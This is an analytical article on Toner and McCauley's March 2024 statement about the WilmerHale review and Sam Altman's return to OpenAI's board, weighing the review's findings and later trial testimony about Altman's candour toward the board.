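# Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley's statement on the WilmerHale review and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI's board

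## What the statement says and what it answered

On 8 March 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, published a hundred-word statement about how the company's board should govern it. Less than four months earlier they had voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had lost their seats when he came back. OpenAI had announced that day that the law firm WilmerHale had finished its review of the firing and that Altman would rejoin the board. Toner and McCauley responded by asking the new directors to hold the company to its mission and naming three kinds of conduct that they said should be unacceptable.

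### OpenAI's board and the firing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity; by AGI the company means, roughly, an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power and set up a for-profit company to raise them. OpenAI (2019) described the new company as "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a limited return, at most 100 times their money for the first round of investors, and anything beyond the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that its duty to OpenAI's charter came before their own financial stake. That structure was still in force in 2023. (Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit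 has controlled a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission.)

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Toner joined in September 2021, when she was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. By April 2026 she was leading CSET as interim executive director, according to CSET (2026). In OpenAI (2021), Altman welcomed her appointment to the board and praised her understanding of AI and her "emphasis on safety". Neither woman worked for OpenAI or held equity in it.

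On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive and director: Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he then quit. The board wrote in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example.

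By Monday night, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, unless the directors resigned and took Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers, who included Sutskever, told the directors that they "do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", in a passage that Fortune (2023) printed.

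The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports its terms. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not get his board seat back, The Day reported. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) reports that the outgoing directors also won a commitment to an independent investigation of both Altman's conduct and the events around his removal. Taylor and Summers, sitting as a Special Committee of the board, hired WilmerHale to conduct it on 8 December.

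### 8 March 2024

Three months later, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published only a summary of its findings. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the prior board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their discretion in firing him, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". On the Special Committee's recommendation, the board endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, declared its "full confidence" in both men, and restored the board seat Altman had lost in November.

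Three other people joined the board with him. OpenAI (2024) introduced them as Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a former head of the Facebook app. The board grew from three members to seven. Only Altman and D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, had sat on it before the firing. The board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and promised an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy.

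Taylor and Altman then held a press call, which O'Brien and Hadero covered for the Associated Press. They quoted Altman as "pleased this whole thing is over" and unhappy about "people with an agenda" who had leaked information to harm the company. He apologised for his handling of a dispute with a former director. Taylor said that the directors owed their duties "to the mission, first and foremost". Altman added on X that he assumed everyone involved sincerely cared about getting AGI right.

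Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024), updated at 6:12 pm Eastern time, opened by reporting that an investigation had "found no wrongdoing", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's summary. Three hours later, Gerut's Fortune article, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), pointed out that OpenAI had attributed the firing to a loss of trust without explaining what had caused that loss. The article did not mention Toner and McCauley's statement, which Toner posted on X the same day and which bears on that question.

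### The text

The statement is seven sentences long, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reproduced it in full in his newsletter, thezvi. Toner and McCauley open by restating OpenAI's mission in the company's standard wording. Taylor had used nearly the same words in that day's announcement, so the two were holding the new board to a standard it had just professed, without having to argue for one of their own.

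Toner and McCauley next write that OpenAI's structure "empowers the board" to put the mission "above all else, including business interests". This is accurate and even understates the rules, since OpenAI wrote in 2019 of an obligation that always came first, while Toner and McCauley claim only a power. The sentence also implies an argument about the firing in November. The revolt that followed had put OpenAI's workforce and its relations with investors at risk within a weekend, and much of the criticism of the directors started from that damage. But if the board may rank the mission above the business, harm to the business cannot by itself prove that the board was wrong to act. Toner and McCauley never state this conclusion outright, though it is the nearest they come to defending the firing.

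They then call accountability important in any company and "paramount" in one building something as potentially world-changing as AGI. They do not accuse OpenAI of making an unsafe product or releasing one recklessly. Toner had already told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. McCauley later explained more fully why trust matters so much to people charged with a mission, in a deposition that a jury heard in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary, she said the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. Part-time directors with legal power over a company can act only on what they know, and much of that comes from the chief executive.

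Toner and McCauley then state their demand as a hope that the new directors will do their job, which they describe as "governing OpenAI and holding it accountable to the mission". They are literally asking for oversight of the company as a whole, and they don't mention any one executive here. "Hope" is a guarded word, given that the board had declared full confidence in its management that day. It suggests that Toner and McCauley did not take it for granted that the directors would do their job.

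Most of the later argument has been about the next line: "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". It goes further than the prior board had gone in public. A chief executive can fail to be "consistently candid" by keeping quiet or half-answering a question, whereas deception means leading someone to believe something false. The announcement of 17 November had no counterpart to manipulation. It did say that Altman's lack of candour hindered the board in its responsibilities, but "hindering" might describe a mere effect, while "resistance" suggests effort. The contrast with OpenAI's summary is sharper still. The company reported that WilmerHale had found a "breakdown in the relationship", which assigns fault to nobody, while deception, manipulation and resistance are all things that one person does to another.

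The list probably condensed a case that the directors had already grouped into categories. In her deposition, McCauley described the board's "buckets of concerns" about Altman as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. The first two closely match the statement, though she testified long after it came out and may have been echoing it.

Toner and McCauley introduce the list with "As we told the investigators", which makes the sentence a report of something that happened during the review as well as a principle no company could dispute. OpenAI had disclosed that WilmerHale interviewed members of the prior board, but had not named them or described what they said. Toner and McCauley confirm that they were among the people who spoke to the firm, and they indicate what they raised. Taken literally, they claim only to have told WilmerHale that such behaviour should be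 unacceptable. But former directors are unlikely to offer only a general view on deception to lawyers reviewing their decision to fire someone, and the natural reading is that they put these charges to the firm. On that reading, WilmerHale had heard the charges before it reached its conclusions, and the absence of the words "deception" and "manipulation" from OpenAI's summary cannot mean that nobody had raised the subject.

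The phrase does not show how well Toner and McCauley supported the charges. They do not mention handing over documents or describing particular episodes, and they do not say how the lawyers responded. Consistent with their statement, WilmerHale could have found the allegations unproven, found them true but insufficient to require a dismissal, or treated some of them as outside its task.

In the last two sentences, Toner and McCauley write that a great many people at OpenAI are doing important work, and they wish those people and the new board success. This is somewhat generous, since nearly all of those employees had called for the prior board's resignation in November. They do not name Altman in these good wishes. In his message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published, he had thanked both women for their effort in reaching the settlement.

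### What Toner and McCauley left out

Toner and McCauley do not name Altman in the statement or cite any incident, date or document. The occasion makes it plain whom they meant, though WilmerHale had also examined Brockman's removal as chairman, and the wording of the sentence on deception does not limit it to one man. A reader with only the statement could neither check the charges nor see how Altman might reply to them.

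Toner and McCauley dispute none of WilmerHale's findings, several of which favored them. The firm had concluded that the prior board acted within its authority and that its announcement of 17 November accurately described its reasons. The finding that product safety had not motivated the firing agreed with what Toner had said in December. Only the judgment that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is in tension with the statement, though the two do not strictly contradict each other, because a board may find conduct unacceptable without being obliged to dismiss the person responsible. Toner and McCauley do not comment on that judgment, ask OpenAI to publish more of the review, or object to Altman's return to the board.

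Toner and McCauley never write that they were right to fire Altman. Toner had defended the firing more directly in December, when she told the Journal that the directors' goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI" and make it better able to achieve its mission. She refused even then to discuss particular incidents, and the statement doesn't discuss them either. She and McCauley returned to the subject at greater length in The Economist that May.

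### How people read it

O'Brien and Hadero called the statement "a parting shot" from two directors who had voted to fire Altman "before getting pushed out themselves". They placed it directly after his remarks on the press call, and quoted the hope that the board would do its job and the line on deception in full. They left out the sentence about business interests. The label fits the statement's timing and tone, but it also makes the statement sound like the losing side's last word in a quarrel, so its request to the people who now held power is easy to overlook.

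Mowshowitz saw more criticism in the statement. He thought Toner and McCauley were saying that things were "very much not fine", that the investigation had not done its job, and that they lacked faith in the new board, although they might still be hopeful. The text supports the first reading reasonably well, because two people satisfied with the outcome would be unlikely to bring up deception that day. The second goes beyond what they wrote. All they say about the investigators is that they spoke to them. Their wording about the new board is cautious, and "lacked faith" may be too strong, since they had agreed to its first three members in November and were now wishing it success.

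Mowshowitz was not a neutral reader. Elsewhere in the same post he argued that the investigation "probably was not real", and he complained that none of the three new board members had known views on AI. But he acknowledged that there was not much more anyone could say about the statement, because Toner and McCauley were still "unable or unwilling to share any details".

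## What the review decided and what it left open

When Altman returned in November 2023, he told staff in a message on OpenAI's website that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee the review. D'Angelo was not on the Special Committee, and OpenAI did not explain why. As a member, he would have been reviewing his own decision to fire Altman.

### Who ran the review, and how

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, two senior partners at WilmerHale. Companies regularly hire the firm for internal investigations. Sahni had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was about to become the firm's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023).

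Altman helped choose the people who oversaw the investigation of him. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes text messages that came out in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. On 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return, Altman proposed to Microsoft's executives a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Summers was a concession. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was "so mercurial", and Altman replied that he would accept Summers because he wanted to save the company. Taylor and Summers later pointed out that the prior board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both accounts can be right, since the new board was part of a settlement between Altman and the prior board. Taylor and Summers have a fair claim to neutrality because both sides accepted them, though Altman, who was one of those sides, was also the subject of the inquiry.

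Over three months, WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board and others they found themselves, and they briefed Taylor and Summers several times. OpenAI's summary does not list those issues or explain how the lawyers dealt with witnesses who contradicted each other.

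### The findings

OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had reached these conclusions:

- A "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the prior board led to the events of 17 November.
- The prior board's public post of that day "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that firing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.
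- Their decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Nor did it arise from the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.
- They acted "on an abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no advance notice, made no full inquiry, and gave Altman no opportunity to answer their concerns.
- They had "broad discretion" to dismiss him and stayed within it.
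- His conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review's findings were more favourable to the prior board than much of the coverage suggested. WilmerHale concluded that the board's charge about Altman's candour was not a pretext, though many people had guessed that it was. Taylor went slightly further on the press call, telling reporters that the review had found the prior board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*. The written summary does not include that phrase. Two years later, Altman was asked about the charge under oath and said he still had "doubts that was the full reason", the Daily Journal reported.

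However, even if the directors' account of their reasons was accurate, they may have sincerely believed that Altman was misleading them and been wrong. OpenAI reported no conclusion from WilmerHale on whether he misled them.

The criticisms of the prior board all concern procedure, and they would be just as valid if every suspicion about Altman were correct. But a hearing would have tested the directors' evidence as well as being fair to Altman, and directors who skip one are more likely to make a mistake.

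### May, must and should

WilmerHale found that OpenAI's board was allowed to fire Altman but not required to. Most dismissals of chief executives are like this. Boards fire them over poor results, a bad temper or a loss of confidence, though no rule requires it. The only question left in such cases is whether the board should have done it, and the summary contains no finding on that.

Reporters quickly went beyond what the review had decided. Good Morning America told its audience that, according to the board, WilmerHale had found that Altman's removal "wasn't warranted". This changed a finding that the board did not have to remove him into a finding that it should not have. Even Mowshowitz, who distrusted the investigation, opened his post on thezvi by describing it as "finding no wrongdoing anywhere".

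Taylor gave his own opinion when he announced that the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were "the right leaders for OpenAI". But the decision to rehire Altman rested on different facts from the decision to fire him, since by 21 November nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave. A director could consistently believe that the board was right to fire him on the Friday and to take him back the following Tuesday.

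The findings settle little about honesty, as an invented case shows. Suppose the director of a small museum tells her trustees that an insurer has approved a loan of paintings when it has not yet replied. The trustees find out and dismiss her that evening without asking for her side. Donors protest, the trustees step down, and their successors reinstate her and hire a lawyer to investigate. He reports that the old trustees had lost trust in her and gave their true reason for dismissing her, but that they acted hastily, and that the museum's rules allowed the dismissal but did not require it. He is right, and so is the former trustee who then writes to the local newspaper that misleading a board should be unacceptable.

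If the director had instead misread an email and honestly thought the approval had come through, the lawyer could still submit the same report.

OpenAI's summary, like the lawyer's report, is equally compatible with the statement, in which Toner and McCauley spoke of deception, and with Altman's 2026 testimony. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

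It seems fair to infer from the words "did not mandate removal" that WilmerHale's lawyers, after reading 30,000 documents, had apparently not found the sort of misconduct, such as theft or fraud, that would leave a board no choice, and this counts somewhat in Altman's favor. Someone defending him could go further and argue that WilmerHale must have found no lies, but only by assuming that a board must always dismiss an executive who lies to it. That assumption is doubtful because boards sometimes keep an executive who has misled them if they think the matter minor or the person hard to replace. OpenAI also did not disclose what standard WilmerHale applied.

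### Safety and motive

Toner did not dispute the finding on product safety, which matched what she had said in December 2023. She also wrote on X that the decision to remove Altman concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work down (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

WilmerHale's finding addresses why four directors acted, not whether OpenAI's products were safe or whether Altman had told the board the truth about them. Concerns about trust and safety can also overlap. If a chief executive misdescribes a safety test, directors may dismiss him for that even if they have no complaint about the product.

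Taylor and Summers later gave the finding a broader meaning. In late May 2024 Toner and McCauley defended the firing in The Economist, and four days later Taylor and Summers replied there that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. As proof they quoted the sentence from the summary about what the decision "did not arise out of". But that sentence mentions "product safety or security", which is much narrower than "any kind of AI safety concern", and nothing in the summary supports the broader wording. The sentence also describes what moved the directors, while "necessitated" is a claim about what their concerns required. That claim has some support elsewhere in the summary, because if Altman's conduct as a whole did not mandate removal, then no part of it did.

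It is also unclear whose allegations OpenAI's reply was meant to refute. Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, presented the reply as an answer to allegations that safety concerns had made Altman's firing necessary. But according to the same report, Toner and McCauley had defended the firing by citing the board's duty to "provide independent oversight" and protect the mission. They also mentioned the departure of senior safety staff, but as something that had gone wrong since they left.

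Taylor and Summers also wrote, as Kachwala reported, that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. This first-hand testimony from two experienced people is relevant to whether he should keep the job, but much less relevant to the dispute about the prior board. For roughly half of those six months, lawyers who reported to these two directors were investigating Altman, and almost anyone would be forthcoming in that position.

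### Objections to the review

Toner complained in 2024 that OpenAI had never published the review's full results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Taylor and Summers replied that they had carefully considered the "ample input" she and McCauley gave, and that the review had "thoroughly examined" the issues she kept raising. This may well be true, but the public has to take their word for it.

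They could have given a more ordinary reason for keeping the findings private. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law when the review began that boards like to use law firms for this work because attorney-client privilege protects what the lawyers find. He added that publicizing the findings is generally against a company's interests. OpenAI had particular reason to be cautious in March 2024, because Musk had just sued it and the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether it had misled investors. So its silence is weak evidence that it had something terrible to hide. The silence still made OpenAI look suspicious, as James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, predicted in the same article when he said secrecy would make it seem "like they have something to hide".

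A second complaint came from someone WilmerHale had interviewed, who told the Washington Post that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Mowshowitz, who quoted the passage on thezvi, took this as a sign that the investigators were not very interested in finding wrongdoing. That conclusion may be too quick, because lawyers hired by a company ordinarily owe confidentiality to the company and not to the employees they question, so many internal investigations work this way. The arrangement was more worrying at OpenAI because Altman was already back in charge, and an employee with damaging information would have been reporting on the boss. The Special Committee responded only with the general statement that many employees and current and former directors had cooperated. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline on 8 March, too late for the review.

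Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, made a similar charge in *An OA update*, a forum comment from shortly before the announcement. Gwern had heard that the investigators were not offering confidentiality and that their inquiry was "narrowly scoped to the firing", and predicted that it would exonerate Altman. This is hearsay, and the Special Committee's account partly contradicts it. Taylor and Summers maintained that they had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for "a comprehensive review", and the lawyers did pursue issues that nobody had raised with the prior board. But OpenAI defined the subject as the events concerning the removal of Altman and Brockman, and investigators could examine those events broadly without considering whether Altman was fit to run the company. Gwern nevertheless described Taylor and Summers as neutral arbitrators whom nobody could stop from putting what they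 wanted in the report.

WilmerHale may never have written a report. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found, according to Tech Brew's summary, that the review had not produced a written report. In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said he and Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. On the day of the announcement OODA Loop had written that the lawyers "submitted their report", but this was probably loose wording, since OpenAI had mentioned a review, a record, findings and briefings, but never a written report.

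Accounts differ on who received the briefings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received one, and Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought Altman's answer appeared to be untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. Farrow added that some board members were now saying the briefing should have happened, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's account.

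OpenAI's March 2024 announcement suggests, but does not establish, that directors outside the Special Committee did not know the review's findings. It said the committee had expressed its confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings". It described the full board as acting on the record WilmerHale had developed and on the committee's recommendation, and did not state that the other directors knew the findings. Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, and by May 2026 Taylor was the only committee member still on the board, according to GeekWire. If Farrow and Marantz are right, a newer director who wants to know what WilmerHale concluded about Altman's honesty has no report to read and would have to ask Taylor, Summers or the lawyers.

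## The evidence for deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight

Toner and McCauley cited no incidents in March 2024. They and several former colleagues have since described quite a few, some of them under oath. The statement's three charges refer to different kinds of conduct, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Deception, in the ordinary sense, means deliberately leading someone to a false belief, which a speaker can do using only true statements. Manipulation means steering people by illegitimate means, such as claiming a consensus that doesn't exist or playing two rivals off against each other. It often involves deception, but a manager can exploit a rivalry without lying to anyone. Resistance to oversight means keeping a board from learning what it needs to know. Staying silent can count, but not if the executive merely forgot to speak. A chief executive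 who lies to a subordinate has deceived that person, but not necessarily the board.

### The podcast and the trial

Toner gave her first detailed account, which was not under oath, on the podcast The TED AI Show in late May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She gave four examples: the launch of ChatGPT, his ownership of an investment fund, his descriptions of OpenAI's safety processes, and an attempt to push her off the board. She said there were others she could not share.

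Most of the sworn evidence comes from Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The trial ran from late April to May 2026 in a federal court in Oakland. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the company's leadership, and his lawyers spent much of their time on Altman's 2023 firing. Jurors watched recorded depositions by Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Sutskever and Altman testified in person.

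On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that Musk had three years to file, and that OpenAI had argued he could not claim for any harm before August 2021. The jury did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) noted, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman was honest. A ruling on the merits might not have settled that, because Musk's claims were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and jurors could have decided those either way without deciding what Altman told his directors in 2023.

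Toner and McCauley have now repeated all three charges under oath. Toner listed Altman's "honesty and candor", his resistance to board oversight and "his manipulation of board processes", according to a Business Insider passage quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley's "buckets of concerns" echo the statement. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she also described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behavior and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. These descriptions are general, and the charges depend on the incidents behind them.

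### What the directors did not know

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling its outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board, but they worked at the company. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she is the mother of four of Musk's children and his lawyers represented her, but nobody seems to contradict her on this point.

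In their Economist reply, Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, based on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Altman hid a momentous decision, since few people at the company expected the reaction that followed. But Taylor and Summers did not claim that anyone had told the directors. The episode is very weak evidence of deception. It is somewhat better evidence of resistance to oversight, because Toner testified that the board often learned of important developments from Twitter and not from Altman, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. However, a habit of not telling the board things could also come from carelessness.

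The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, raises a more serious question. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he regularly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. If he did both, he helped give the directors a false belief about a conflict of interest. Altman testified that he was only temporarily the fund's general partner, the party that legally controls a fund, and never received any money from it. He said that he was the only senior executive without OpenAI equity and that giving the role to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences", as Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026).

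The tax explanation is plausible, and it weakens any suggestion that Altman was enriching himself. But Toner's complaint was that he had not told the board, and he could easily have disclosed a good reason for holding the position. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman also confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

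Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* lists a potential energy deal among the incidents that made Zilis doubt Altman's candor. OpenAI had considered a large agreement with Helion, a nuclear energy company with no product yet, in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. However, the two men had disclosed their investments to the board, so it looks more like a dispute about business judgment. Altman testified that he recuses himself from such transactions.

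### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

Toner also said on the podcast that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. She gave no dates. The closest incident that anyone has described under oath involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release.

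Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". She answered "No" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board's review.

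This is probably the best evidence of deception in the dispute. Murati heard Altman's claim herself and checked it at the time with the person best placed to know, and the subject was important. But Altman made the claim to Murati, not to the directors, so it doesn't establish Toner's charge that he misinformed the board. Two people's accounts of a legal opinion can also conflict innocently, if one of them misheard or mistook a tentative view for a final one. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, which is hard to reconcile with her testimony that she sent it through one.

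### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with the more cautious approach of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Altman thought that a director should not have written it. Toner said on the podcast that he then began lying to other directors to push her out. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, had reported that some directors compared notes on their conversations with Altman and concluded that he had left one of them with the misleading impression that another wanted Toner to go.

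If that account is right, all three charges apply. Altman would have misled a director, used the falsehood to create pressure that had no real basis, and done so to remove someone whose job was to oversee him. Toner said this happened when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, so it would have aggravated the dispute rather than started it.

Altman's objection to the paper was not a pretext. Sutskever, who later voted to fire Altman, testified on 1 October 2025 that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member and had at one point supported asking Toner to leave (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). So Altman had at least one ally on the question, and he might have overestimated how many others agreed and presented a guess as fact.

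Altman apologized for his manner on the press call of 8 March 2024, saying that when he believed a former director was harming OpenAI, he should have acted with "more grace and care". He did not admit to misreporting anybody's views, and he repeated his complaint against her as he apologized.

### What Sutskever and Murati reported

Toner testified that the move to fire Altman started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). After Sutskever spoke to the outside directors, one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever, who wanted the board to dismiss Altman, sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one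 another. Sutskever used a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

Sutskever's answers to Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, showed that much of the memo was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. He had named other possible witnesses in the memo, but he had not interviewed them and did not know of any director who had. When Eddy asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He called the whole process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

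Some of the complaints were also weaker than their headings. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions, which sounds more like indecision than manipulation. Sutskever did have firsthand knowledge of another case. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", and he regarded that as lying.

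Sutskever did not retract the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He confirmed at the trial that he had written the memo, and said he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he was trying to save the company.

Murati's position is less clear. In March 2024, after the New York Times reported on her part in the firing, she told her team that she and Altman had a strong and productive partnership. She wrote that she had given the directors feedback when they asked for it, that Altman already knew all of it, and that she still found their actions "perplexing". Two years later she testified that Altman had "not always" been candid with her by the fall of 2023, and she answered "yes" when asked whether he had undermined her and set executives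 against each other, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

Murati's message and her testimony do not flatly contradict each other. She told the court that her criticism was "completely management related", and she still faulted the directors, who in her view had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had wanted Altman back. She could have distrusted him and still been baffled that the board fired him overnight. Her cheerful description of their partnership is harder to reconcile with her testimony. She had a motive to be kind in the message, because she worked for Altman when she wrote it, and perhaps a motive to be harsh in court, because by 2026 she was running a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. She testified under oath, which is a reason to give the testimony more weight. Toner said in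 her deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati had been unwilling to explain her own role to her staff.

### Altman's answers on the stand

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been "some times in my life when I did not", according to Ruwitch in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He regretted the "misunderstandings" with the board, and recalled that the directors who fired him said he had not been consistently candid but refused to explain further.

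Altman's denial that he had been trying to deceive the board is about intent, so he could maintain it even if several of the things he told people were false. Molo did little to test the denial against particular episodes, at least in the exchanges that reporters recorded. He went through a list of people who had called Altman a liar, combining trial testimony with older criticism from Altman's career, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted him to move on. The list shows that Altman has a bad reputation with some former associates, but each name adds little unless the person can describe something they saw.

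### The argument from pattern

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" of the firing but "a pattern of behavior". She had said earlier on the podcast that Altman could give an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. After years of such explanations, she said, the four directors no longer believed him.

The reasoning is sound in principle, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a board initially sees a one-in-ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that its chief executive habitually misleads it, and that each troubling incident is twice as likely with a habitual misleader as with an honest but disorganized person. One incident raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 percent, and firing him on that basis would be rash. Five independent incidents raise the odds to 32 to 9, or about 78 percent, so directors who kept waiting for a single conclusive lie would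 be ignoring good evidence.

But several incidents together strengthen the case for dishonesty only if each one is itself evidence of it. If a disorganized executive would be just as likely as a dishonest one not to mention a product launch, the omission isn't evidence of dishonesty, and neither are several more like it. The failure to mention ChatGPT's release may be close to such a case. The conflicting accounts of the safety review and of the directors' views on Toner are better evidence, since honest people misreport what a particular colleague thinks less often than they forget to send an email.

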